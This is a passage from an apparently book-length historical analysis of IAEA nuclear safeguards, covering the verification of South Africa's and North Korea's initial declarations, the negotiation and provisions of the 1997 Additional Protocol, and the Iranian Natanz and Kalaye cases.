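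The failure to detect Tarmiya is much harder to blame on timid inspection practice. To request a special inspection there, the IAEA would have needed a reason to suspect that particular site, and before the war no government seems to have understood what it was. Broader access rights alone would not have solved this. In May 1991 inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq and walked through Tarmiya, but they needed the defector, the photographs and the advice of wartime veterans to work out what they had seen.

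## South Africa and North Korea: checking whether a first declaration was complete

When a state first accepts safeguards, inspectors take the opening figure for its accounts from the state's initial report, which lists its nuclear material. They have no earlier balance to check that figure against. If the state leaves 50 kg of highly enriched uranium out of that report, every later balance will still add up without it.

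South Africa submitted its initial report in October 1991 and North Korea in May 1992. Both had been producing nuclear material outside safeguards for years, so inspectors had to estimate how much each state had ever made, subtract what it had used or lost, and compare the result with the declared stock. The IAEA did this under ordinary comprehensive safeguards agreements, several years before the Additional Protocol.

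### Rebuilding South Africa's production history

South Africa made its highly enriched uranium at the Pilot Enrichment Plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, between January 1978 and November 1989. A second plant made low enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station.

The natural first check is a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant only sorts isotopes, so the uranium-235 in the feed should reappear in the enriched product, in the depleted uranium left over (the tails) or in losses. If the feed contained more uranium-235 than these combined, the plant may have made undeclared product. An IAEA team calculated the balance for both South African plants, and IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy at each.

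The likely cause was poor measurement of the tails. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the plants, saw little financial value in this depleted uranium and had no formal programme to control the quality of its measurements. A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in its tails needs about 290 kg of feed to make 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium. The tails then contain about 1.15 kg of uranium-235, more than the 0.9 kg in the product. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the measured tails concentration would shift the balance by 0.14 kg, or 16% of the uranium-235 in the product. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) estimates that the pilot plant's highly enriched output contained 677 kg of uranium-235. For that output, the same error would come to more than 100 kg, over four significant quantities.

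The AEC had also calculated MUF every year for its financial audits. The team received these figures but set them aside as too uncertain, partly because plant managers had been unwilling to interrupt production so that staff could drain the equipment and measure its contents.

Inspectors therefore tried a second method, estimating how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made. That depends on how many of its stages were working, for how long and how well. The AEC handed over its feed and product registers, its logs of which stages were running, and its electricity readings. Many of these went back to the mid-1970s, far beyond the required five years. In PNNL's *South Africa*, the inspector responsible for the enrichment work recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. He says in PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa* that he learned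 the declared figure only after giving his own, so it could not have influenced his estimate.

Electricity use was a useful cross-check because a plant that secretly made extra product would have used extra power. However, the power data began in 1980, so they didn't cover the first 19 months of highly enriched uranium production, from January 1978 until technical problems stopped the plant in August 1979.

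Somebody could also have forged the records. South Africa let the IAEA take away a few samples, and the FBI and agencies in other countries tested their age and all confirmed the dates. The inspector had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognise the habits of the individual staff who wrote them, which he thought nobody could fake.

Even genuine records needed explaining. Chemical losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials had affected its output. Inspectors relied on the operators and scientists who had struggled with these losses to explain them, and the inspector believes his team would have had no chance without their help.

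The team made four more visits after its 1992 report and reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC officials. This greatly reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the plant's output was consistent with its feed, and that the declared highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have made. The discrepancy at the second plant was still unresolved because the team had given low enriched uranium a lower priority.

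### The weapons disclosure of March 1993

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had completed six and made the uranium core for a seventh. Workers had melted down the cores and returned the last of the uranium to the AEC on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The initial report had therefore already listed this uranium as ordinary stock.

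The 1992 finding, that nothing suggested the inventory was incomplete, still held after South Africa disclosed its weapons program. Inspectors could also have taken the inventory as a strong hint about the weapons. Perricos, who also worked on the South African case, says in the PNNL interview that the stock was too large to have been made just for the country's research reactor.

Site visits had been less informative. In 1992 the team went to Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp on its floor. Their hosts described the building as a store and workshop. Inspectors took environmental samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. A year later they learned that South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests. It had abandoned the site in 1977 without exploding anything, so there was no residue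 to detect.

The disclosure let inspectors check how South Africa had used its uranium as well as how much it had made. Albright estimates that about 478 kg went to the weapons programme. About 385 kg of this went into the seven cores, and most of the rest became scrap that the programme recycled. The team compared the AEC's records with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had run the weapons programme since 1979. IAEA inspectors concluded that all the highly enriched uranium had been returned. They also matched serial numbers on surviving weapon parts to the log books for each device.

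South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by 23 March, the day before the announcement. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices. The AEC completed the first device in November 1979, using material from the months before the electricity data began. The IAEA's conclusion about highly enriched uranium is still fairly strong, because the production and transfer records supported it separately. The agency's account of the weapons programme's history relied more on interviews and surviving papers.

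### How much could still be missing

Albright's figures give a rough idea of how far off an honest declaration can be. South Africa stated in 1991 that the pilot plant had produced and used about 921 kg of highly enriched uranium. The AEC and inspectors later recovered, identified or measured about 70 kg more, raising the total to about 993 kg. The additional material contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. These are outside estimates, because South Africa still keeps the exact amount secret (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

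The extra uranium was in scrap, filters, powders and equipment, and nobody had hidden enough metal for a bomb. Some of the uranium was so hard to recover that it was probably waste. The IAEA and South Africa then spent years measuring small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums at Pelindaba. Albright describes the resulting changes as relatively small.

South Africa could not have given a precise figure in 1991 because its own staff had never measured everything. A correction of 30 kg is only about 4% of the uranium-235 in the plant's highly enriched output, but it is nominally enough for a weapon. When the IAEA called the declaration "consistent" with the records in 1993, it could not have meant consistent to within one significant quantity. A government that had hidden 25 kg of metal well might have passed the same checks, although it would also have had to keep dozens of cooperative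 engineers from revealing it.

### North Korea's plutonium and waste

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Its initial report listed a small reactor at Yongbyon and a nearly finished reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had used this plant once, in 1990, to extract a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods. Its officials also described an experiment in the 1970s that had yielded a few grams. They said they had gone from that experiment to building a full-scale plant without a pilot plant.

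Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the liquid waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes whose proportions depend partly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. The plutonium extracted from a batch of fuel should have the same mixture as the traces left in its waste. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes existing americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows roughly when the plutonium was separated.

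By July 1992 the results no longer matched the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste did not match each other. This suggested that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared, as well as waste from producing the declared plutonium that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing campaigns. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the samples were like two gloves that didn't make a pair (IAEA, 1993).

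The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. A small waste sample can reveal that another batch existed, but its isotopes are the same whether the batch was large or small. Blix said the undeclared plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms. A few grams could have come from laboratory work, while several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

To narrow this down, inspectors needed the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that reprocessing produces about 200 cubic metres of waste per kilogram. At that rate, the waste from one significant quantity would fill about 1,600 cubic metres, which is difficult to store without a purpose-built facility.

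### The hidden sites and the special inspection

Governments gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two likely storage sites at Yongbyon. One was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. IAEA officials visited it in September 1992 and saw a single storey containing military equipment. Photographs taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since concealed. The other site resembled a waste store that inspectors already knew from Tuwaitha in Iraq. In the autumn of 1992 North Korea covered the Yongbyon site with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

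Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. After two months of talks failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. The IAEA had never asked for one at an undeclared site. It wanted access to both places, permission to take samples, and more of the plant's records.

North Korea objected that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. Blix replied that a state could not exempt a site from inspection by putting military equipment on it. The second objection is also weak, because the IAEA's own samples had raised the suspicion and the photographs only suggested where to look. When the Board of Governors met later in February, IAEA staff showed it the photographs in a closed session. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the Board's acceptance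 of such evidence as notable.

On 25 February the Board called for access without delay. North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and two days later announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA offered to protect military secrets at the sites, but North Korea still refused to let inspectors in.

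The refusal exposed a limit in the agreement, which lets the IAEA enter additional places only with the state's consent, even in a special inspection. If the state refuses, the Board can declare the matter urgent and then report the state to the Security Council. This procedure led to a clear finding against North Korea within two months, but without the samples the IAEA still could not say how much plutonium was missing.

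### When declared material gives a hidden activity away

In Iraq, counting the declared fuel revealed almost nothing about the secret programme, which used its own uranium. At Yongbyon, the undeclared plutonium seems to have come from the same installations as the declared plutonium, and it left traces in waste that inspectors could sample. If North Korea had used a separate reactor and reprocessing plant, the samples from the Radiochemical Laboratory could have matched its declaration. Such measurements can expose hidden work only if it shared material or equipment with declared work.

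They also require at least two things that must agree if the declaration is true, such as plutonium and its waste, or an enrichment plant's output and its electricity use. A cheat then has to falsify all of them consistently. North Korea probably did not realise how much inspectors could learn. According to the inspectors in PNNL's *DPRK*, the country voluntarily let them take samples and wipe surfaces just after the IAEA had improved its laboratory methods because of Iraq. A government that has studied the case would be more careful about what it lets inspectors sample.

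Inspectors also need the evidence to survive. South Africa could have discarded most of its plant records without breaking any safeguards rule, which would have left inspectors little from which to reconstruct past production. In North Korea, the fuel still inside the small reactor offered another way to estimate past production. By measuring selected rods from known positions, inspectors could have judged how long the fuel had been there and whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. In late May 1994, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that his inspectors had been unable to take proper samples. According to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, workers piled the rods into storage baskets in no particular order, which made the tests impossible.

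## The Additional Protocol: from checking declarations to looking for omissions

The IAEA began changing its rules while inspectors were still searching Iraq. In 1991 Blix told a US Senate committee that the inspection system needed "sharper teeth". He wanted access to more places and more information from governments, including what their intelligence services knew. Governments took six years to agree on how much of this to give the agency, and the main result was the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

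### Changes within existing powers

The Board of Governors started with steps that needed no new legal authority. In February 1992 it confirmed that the IAEA could use special inspections to look for undeclared material, but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find the phrase ambiguous. Board members may have expected few violations, or they may have wanted inspectors to hold back even when they suspected one. The Board also avoided saying whether inspectors could use information from other governments. Germany and Belgium complained, and a year later the Board accepted the satellite photographs of Yongbyon.

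At the same meeting the Board replaced the 180-day rule for new plants and called on states to inform the IAEA as soon as they decided to build one. India and Zaire had objected that such early information was trivial and expensive to collect. A state that hid a building site could now be in breach years before any uranium arrived there. However, each government still had to write the new deadline into its own detailed arrangements with the IAEA.

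Agreement on reporting trade was harder to reach. In January 1992 Blix's staff proposed that states report all exports, imports and production of nuclear material, along with trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would then check that the equipment had reached the stated plant and stayed there. Governments objected to the cost, and Blix asked them what price they were prepared to pay for confidence that a state was keeping its pledge. By February 1993 all that was left was a voluntary scheme covering trade in nuclear material and exports of listed equipment. Buyers did not have to report the equipment, so the IAEA often had nothing to compare a seller's report with.

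### Programme 93+2

In April 1993 a group of outside experts that advised Blix's office recommended that inspectors sample the environment for traces of nuclear work and systematically use published and government information. The group also suggested that inspectors could check a state's spent fuel less often if they were confident that the state had no hidden reprocessing plant. Germany's delegate worried that the agency would look like an "international police force".

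The IAEA set up Programme 93+2 that November to test these ideas, naming it for the starting year and the two years the work was supposed to take. A manager, six task officers and staff from the legal and external relations divisions studied costs and legal questions. The agency also organised trials of environmental sampling in 12 countries. In March 1995 the Board endorsed the programme's general direction and declared that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

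The IAEA's staff then divided the measures by legal authority. Part 1 contained those that existing comprehensive safeguards agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors already had access, buying commercial satellite images, monitoring equipment remotely and reading open sources. The Board let the agency go ahead with these in June 1995. Part 2 contained measures that needed new authority, including access to more places at short notice.

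The older agreements already covered all nuclear material, declared or not, so it may not be obvious why new authority was necessary. Spain argued for interpreting them in light of their purpose, perhaps with a declaration by the Board to settle the interpretation, while Egypt preferred a narrow reading. The IAEA's staff favored caution, as Rosenthal and colleagues recount in their history of the negotiation. Each agreement was a contract between the agency and a particular state, so the agency could not reinterpret it alone, and a state that gave extra access voluntarily could later withdraw it. A separate legal instrument would be more stable, although a government could decline to sign it.

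### What governments fought over

A committee open to all member states negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the principal author was Laura Rockwood, then a lawyer at the IAEA.

The most common complaint was about fairness. When the Board debated the draft in June 1996, 28 of the 32 governments that spoke commented on whether the new measures should apply to every state, and many wanted them to. Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Japan, did not want to bear burdens that the nuclear-weapon states escaped. The five weapon states eventually agreed to accept at least some of the measures. The United States accepted them all but kept the right to exclude places on national security grounds, while Russia and China accepted only those relevant to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.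 India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the NPT, opposed extending the measures to themselves. Germany was reluctant for industrial reasons. According to one account that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, a telephone call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl changed Germany's position.

Private companies caused a more practical problem. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred firms, most of which also did non-nuclear work, and that no country would open all such firms to inspectors. Some governments also doubted that their constitutions let them force a private laboratory to report its research or admit a foreign official. The committee therefore required states to make "every reasonable effort" in such cases, so a state that tries but fails to get the information or access may still comply.

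Several proposals were dropped before the committee met. The IAEA's staff had wanted information about commercial, industrial and military premises near nuclear sites, and about nuclear research at universities. They had also considered reports on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The United States argued that a state could most easily develop a secret programme around these technologies. It was probably right, judging by Iraq's purchases of machine tools and special steel, but the draft that went to the committee contained no general duty to report dual-use goods.

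### What a state must declare

A state that brings the protocol into force has 180 days to submit a declaration and must update it every year. Most of the contents would never appear in material accounts:

- government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium mine to waste store), even if it uses no nuclear material
- the location and output of uranium mines and ore plants, and large stocks of uranium too impure for the older procedures
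- a map of each nuclear site, with a description of every building on it
- material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, such as the fuel element from which Iraqi scientists extracted plutonium
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Two further lists cover equipment. The first contains 15 manufacturing activities, about half of them related to enrichment, such as making centrifuges and electromagnetic separators. The state must declare the location and scale of this work. The second identifies equipment whose export the state must report every three months. It repeats the list from the 1993 voluntary scheme, so it covers only goods specially designed or prepared for nuclear use.

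These duties can work when a government wants to comply. In 2004, when South Korea brought its protocol into force, it told the IAEA that scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The amount had no military value, but South Korea should have declared the experiment at the time. A government determined to cheat will lie, and the IAEA then depends on what its inspectors can see for themselves.

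### Complementary access

The protocol's name for the additional visits is complementary access. The grounds for a visit depend on the place.

| Place | When the IAEA may ask to go | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site; mines, ore plants and exempted material | On a selective basis, without a specific suspicion | No general exception |
| Declared research without nuclear material; listed manufacturers | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
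| Any other location the IAEA names | To resolve a question or an inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | Every reasonable effort at a neighbouring location or by other means |

Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a visit. If they are already at a nuclear site for an inspection, they can ask to enter another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. For places beyond the nuclear sites, a question about whether a declaration is complete can be enough for the IAEA to request access. Brazil and China had wanted to require the agency to find an inconsistency first. The agency usually has to let the state answer the question before requesting access, and it is not allowed to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

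A state can also ask for managed access, an arrangement that protects commercial secrets, safety or information that could help others build a bomb. The state might cover a control panel or lead inspectors along a route that avoids a secret process. These measures must not prevent inspectors from doing what is needed to establish that nothing undeclared is there. If the state and the IAEA cannot agree on what that requires, the IAEA has to take the matter to the Board, as it did with North Korea.

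The protocol gives inspectors much less access than they had in Iraq after the war, when they could go anywhere without notice. A day's notice may be enough time to remove equipment, but removing every trace of uranium from a building is much harder, which is why sampling matters so much to the protocol.

### How a swipe reveals enrichment

An enrichment plant leaks tiny amounts of uranium gas when workers connect pipes or change containers. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms particles that settle on floors, ledges and clothing. Each particle keeps the mixture of isotopes that the gas had when it escaped.

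An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals the cloth in bags, and the IAEA sends it to a specialised laboratory. Analysts find individual uranium particles and measure them with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight. A particle one micrometre across is too small to see but contains around ten billion uranium atoms. Even in natural uranium, more than 70 million of those are uranium-235, which is enough to measure the proportion of uranium-235 in the particle.

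Measuring particles one at a time is important because an average can hide a single enriched particle. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90%. If the laboratory dissolved them all together, it would measure an average of about 0.8% uranium-235, close to the natural 0.7%. Analyzing each particle separately could reveal the enriched one. Depleted particles are also informative because they may be waste from enrichment.

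The method is less informative about quantity and date. A single particle of highly enriched uranium could come from a gram of product or a tonne, and it might have arrived years earlier on second-hand equipment. Inspectors therefore have to compare the result with the plant's history and with samples from elsewhere. The method also works only where somebody has handled nuclear material, so samples from a factory that has made centrifuges but never fed uranium into one can show no trace of it.

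The protocol provides for sampling on two scales. Location-specific sampling covers a place and its immediate surroundings, and can include soil, water and plants as well as swipes. Wide-area sampling would collect material at many points across a region to find a plant at an unknown location. This would address the hardest part of the problem, but Britain doubted the value of long-range monitoring as early as 1993, and Programme 93+2 reached no firm conclusion about its feasibility. The protocol lets the IAEA use wide-area sampling only after the Board approves the method and procedures, which it has not done.

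### The broader conclusion

A team in Vienna now evaluates each state as a whole instead of facility by facility. Using a method that grew out of Programme 93+2, it works out the routes by which that state could obtain material for a weapon. A centrifuge route, for example, needs uranium ore, a plant to turn it into gas, workshops to make rotors, and a building for the centrifuges.

The team considers what traces each step would leave, then looks for them in declarations, inspection results, trade data, satellite images, scientific papers and information from governments. If a paper describes rotor tests that the state has not declared, the IAEA can ask about them and, if the answer is inadequate, request access. France warned in 1994 that feeding computers with data might become an end in itself. The risk is real, because more information helps only if someone on the team can recognise evidence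 such as a rotor test.

If the team finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful use. The agency draws this "broader conclusion" only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For states without the protocol, the agency's yearly statement covers only declared material. The broader conclusion also lets the IAEA reduce some routine inspections, the trade that the outside experts proposed in 1993.

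The reassurance this provides depends on how likely the team is to notice a hidden programme, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Suppose one state in 50 had such a programme. If the evaluation caught half of them, a clean result would reduce the chance that a particular state had one from 2% to about 1%. If it caught nine in ten, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. The IAEA can give at least approximate error rates for material accountancy, but it can't give a similar figure for its ability to find plants it has never heard of.

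### Would it have caught Iraq?

Suppose Iraq had adopted the protocol in the mid-1980s and then lied in its declarations, as it did in April 1991. Inspectors would have done best at Tuwaitha. During a routine visit, they could have asked to enter building 80 on two hours' notice, and from the spring of 1988 they would have found separators there. If Iraq had somehow removed them, swipe samples would probably still have picked up particles of enriched or depleted uranium. Samples from other buildings might have exposed the plutonium work and the conversion of uranium into metal and separator feed. In November 1990, inspectors might even have come across the half-installed equipment for recovering uranium from reactor fuel.

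However, the protocol lets the state draw the boundary of a nuclear site. Iraq could have drawn it tightly around the reactors, fuel laboratory and store, leaving building 80 outside. Such a boundary would have looked strange inside a fenced research centre, and the IAEA could have asked about neighbouring buildings that seemed connected to the site. But Iraq would more likely have moved the work elsewhere before accepting such a protocol. The move would have delayed and inconvenienced Iraq but not necessarily stopped it.

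Iraq's uranium supply could also have given inspectors a lead. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at its Al Qaim phosphate works and used it to feed a conversion plant at Al Jesira. (They write that Iraq had properly declared its imports from Niger and Portugal, whereas Thorne counted some uranium from both countries as undeclared.) The Al Qaim concentrate could in principle provide feed for about ten significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium. The protocol would have required Iraq to declare Al Qaim and its output, and inspectors could have visited. They would not have kept detailed accounts of the concentrate, but they could have asked where so much of it had gone. Al Jesira would have been much harder to find unless that question led them to it.

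Detecting Tarmiya would have depended on a tip. At least one government suspected the site before the war, although it had the wrong enrichment method in mind. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a lead at the time, because a special inspection would have needed much stronger evidence. Under the protocol, the IAEA could have used the suspicion to justify asking to take samples with 24 hours' notice. Swipe samples taken there in 1991 contained nuclear traces, so samples taken in late 1990, when the separators were running, would probably have contained them too. Inspectors who visited before Iraq brought in uranium would have found only an oddly large electricity supply.

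Governments might not have passed on the tip. In the year before the war, some were tracking and intercepting Iraqi purchases for centrifuges but told the IAEA nothing. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this was partly because the purchases did not show where in Iraq the work was being done. The protocol's export reports would have had the same weakness. They would also have missed anything a supplier sold without its government's knowledge, as well as the unfinished iron cores Iraq ordered for its separators. The IAEA could have asked Iraq what the equipment was for, but it would still have needed to know where to look to discover the work at Rashdiya.

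Inspectors using the protocol would probably have missed Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer. Ash Sharqat contained no uranium for a swipe to detect. The earlier deadline for reporting new plants would have made Iraq's failure to report it a violation, but would not have helped inspectors find it. Al Atheer was for developing the weapon, and the protocol's lists cover the production of nuclear material, not explosives tests or bomb design. The protocol is therefore strongest close to places a state has already declared. Further away, it mostly gives inspectors a better way to act on information from others.

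### Who has joined, and whether the rest must

By March 2009, 90 members of the NPT had concluded an Additional Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues named six states without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Mexico joined in 2011 and Iraq in 2012. By the mid-2020s more than 140 states had a protocol in force, and the IAEA was drawing the broader conclusion for about 75 of them each year. For most of the others, the IAEA had not finished its evaluation, so a state that joins does not receive that conclusion immediately.

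The remaining states have different reasons. Brazil wants to protect its centrifuge design and its nuclear submarine project, and objects to new obligations while the weapon states keep their arsenals. Argentina has been unwilling to sign without Brazil, since the two countries inspect each other through a joint agency. Egypt links its position to Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Saudi Arabia has also stayed out, and its crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a bomb if Iran did. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a state has something to hide, wants to keep the option of a weapon, or wants something in return for signing.

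Supporters of the protocol argue that it has become part of the standard the NPT requires, because the treaty calls for safeguards in accordance with the IAEA's "safeguards system", which in their view now includes the protocol. The protocol's foreword uses the word "standard" more narrowly. As Rosenthal and colleagues quote it, the Board told the Director General to use the model as the standard text for protocols with states that have comprehensive agreements. This prevents a state that decides to join from bargaining away individual measures, but doesn't oblige a state to join.

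Later practice also supports the view that joining is voluntary. In 2010 the members of the NPT agreed that concluding a protocol was each state's sovereign decision. In 2017 states without nuclear weapons negotiated a treaty banning them, and it did not make the protocol compulsory for its members either. Exporters have applied more pressure. In 2011 the main nuclear supplier countries made an Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they accepted a regional inspection arrangement in the meantime, which suited Argentina and Brazil.

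## Natanz and Fordow: two enrichment plants made public from outside

The Model Additional Protocol dates from May 1997. Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, became public in August 2002, and Fordow, a smaller plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom, became public in September 2009. The two cases only partly tested the reformed inspection system, because Iran was not applying the protocol at either time. It had not yet signed in 2002, and it stopped applying the protocol more than three years before Fordow became public. Inspectors were working under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement of 1974, much as they had in Iraq, but they now had swipe samples, commercial satellite images and a Board of Governors that expected them to look for omissions.

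### An exile group names Natanz

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said at a press conference that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) notes that only some of the group's information later proved accurate. It also cites former officials who said the United States already knew about at least some of the activity. Before then, the IAEA had worried that Iran was withholding information but had never found it in violation of its safeguards agreement.

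The exiles described Natanz as a fuel plant. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published satellite images of the site and argued that Iran was building a centrifuge plant there.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, had asked Iran about the reports in September. Iran agreed to an October visit, which was postponed to 21–22 February 2003. During the visit, Iran declared two plants at Natanz, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The pilot plant would hold about 1,000 centrifuges, and more than 100 casings were already in place. The commercial plant, mostly underground, would hold over 50,000.

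Iran had started building in 2001, but hiding the construction was not clearly a breach because its arrangements with the IAEA still contained the old 180-day rule for new plants. Iran left little time at the pilot plant, where it fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge on 25 June 2003, only 124 days after the visit began. The IAEA's later list of Iran's failures does not include Natanz. The exiles had also named a heavy-water plant at Arak, which Iran had no duty to declare under its safeguards agreement.

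### Undeclared uranium and a renovated workshop

Iran's clearer breach was failing to declare uranium it had imported. In February 2003 it admitted that in 1991 it had imported 1,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and 800 kg of two other uranium compounds. The supplier country had confirmed the sale shortly before, after repeated questions from the IAEA. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identifies China as the source of the gas.

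Iran said it had not needed to report the import because the total was below one "effective kilogram", a weighted unit equal to ten tonnes of natural uranium. The IAEA replied that this threshold only determined whether a state had to give advance notice. A state had to report any import of uranium pure enough for enrichment, whatever the amount. The shipment's value to Iran was as test material. It contained about 9.5 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity even if Iran could have extracted all of it.

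In March, inspectors found that one of the small gas cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said 1.9 kg of gas had leaked through faulty valves. The missing gas contained only about 9 grams of uranium-235. Inspectors could not have noticed so small a loss in the accounts of a large plant, but they could detect it here because the gas was in a sealed container of known weight. Accountancy had begun to expose hidden work, but only after another government had confirmed the material existed.

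Inspectors suspected that Iran had used the uranium gas to test centrifuges. Iran denied this, and its officials said they had developed the machines in about five years using published information and computer simulations. IAEA centrifuge experts who visited in June 2003 did not believe them. According to the IAEA's August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the experts recognised an early European design and judged that nobody could have reached the level seen at Natanz without running uranium gas through the machines.

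The likely place for such tests was the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that Iran had passed off as a watch factory. Open sources had linked it to enrichment. In February Iran acknowledged that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts but refused a visit, saying that only an Additional Protocol would require it to accept such visits and sampling. Iran's argument had some merit, since only the protocol covers workshops that just make parts.

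Iran let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, but allowed no sampling until August. By then it had moved the equipment elsewhere and renovated one of the buildings. It told inspectors that it was converting a storage space into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of both low and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared inventory.

The Board had demanded a full declaration from Iran by the end of October 2003. On 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. Soon afterwards, it told the IAEA's experts that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kg. The workshop had therefore been a small, undeclared enrichment facility.

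### The disputed origin of the particles

Inspectors had found the first enriched particles at Natanz, in baseline samples they took at the pilot plant between March and June 2003, before Iran introduced any uranium there. The samples contained highly enriched particles, although Iran had declared no material that could have been their source. Iran blamed contamination from centrifuge parts it had bought abroad, which meant giving up its claim that the programme was home-grown. In August it said that it had decided to develop centrifuges in 1985 and had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

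Over the next year the IAEA took about 300 samples at places where Iran had made, handled or stored centrifuge parts. The results, in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), mostly favoured Iran's explanation:

- Imported parts carried both low and highly enriched uranium, while parts made in Iran carried mainly low enriched uranium.
- Samples from imported parts and from Kalaye contained uranium enriched to as much as 70%, but almost no depleted uranium. A plant that had enriched uranium to that level would have produced far more depleted uranium than product.
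- Many particles contained unusually high levels of uranium-236, which forms in reactors. This suggested that somebody had enriched uranium recovered from spent fuel.

Other results fitted less well. Particles enriched to about 36% were concentrated in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that had been there. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure" quotes the IAEA as saying that the contamination in the room suggested "more than just trace quantities" of such material. It also cites diplomats who said inspectors were confident that the parts had come from Pakistan through the smuggling network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. But not all the highly enriched particles appeared to come from the country that had supplied most of the parts.

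By November 2004 the IAEA had judged that the evidence, on balance, tended to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination, but it could not rule out undeclared enrichment or an undeclared purchase of enriched uranium. The IAEA (2006) reported no further progress on the question.

If the particles came from imported parts, as Iran said, the swipes had picked up traces of another country's enrichment. The particles were most useful to inspectors as a reason to ask questions, because Iran had to explain where it got the parts and the agency could check that explanation with other governments.

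### Iran applies the protocol, then stops

In October 2003 Iran agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. It signed on 18 December and said it would act as though the protocol were in force until its parliament ratified it, but the parliament never did.

Inspectors gained some useful access. That December, they examined two mass spectrometers at a laboratory in Karaj. Iran had left both out of its October declaration, which was supposed to be complete. It acknowledged using them for a laser enrichment programme. It had dismantled the programme's pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad before letting inspectors visit. In January 2004, under further questioning, Iran admitted having drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. It filed its first declarations under the protocol in May, and inspectors then visited its uranium mines and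 ore plants.

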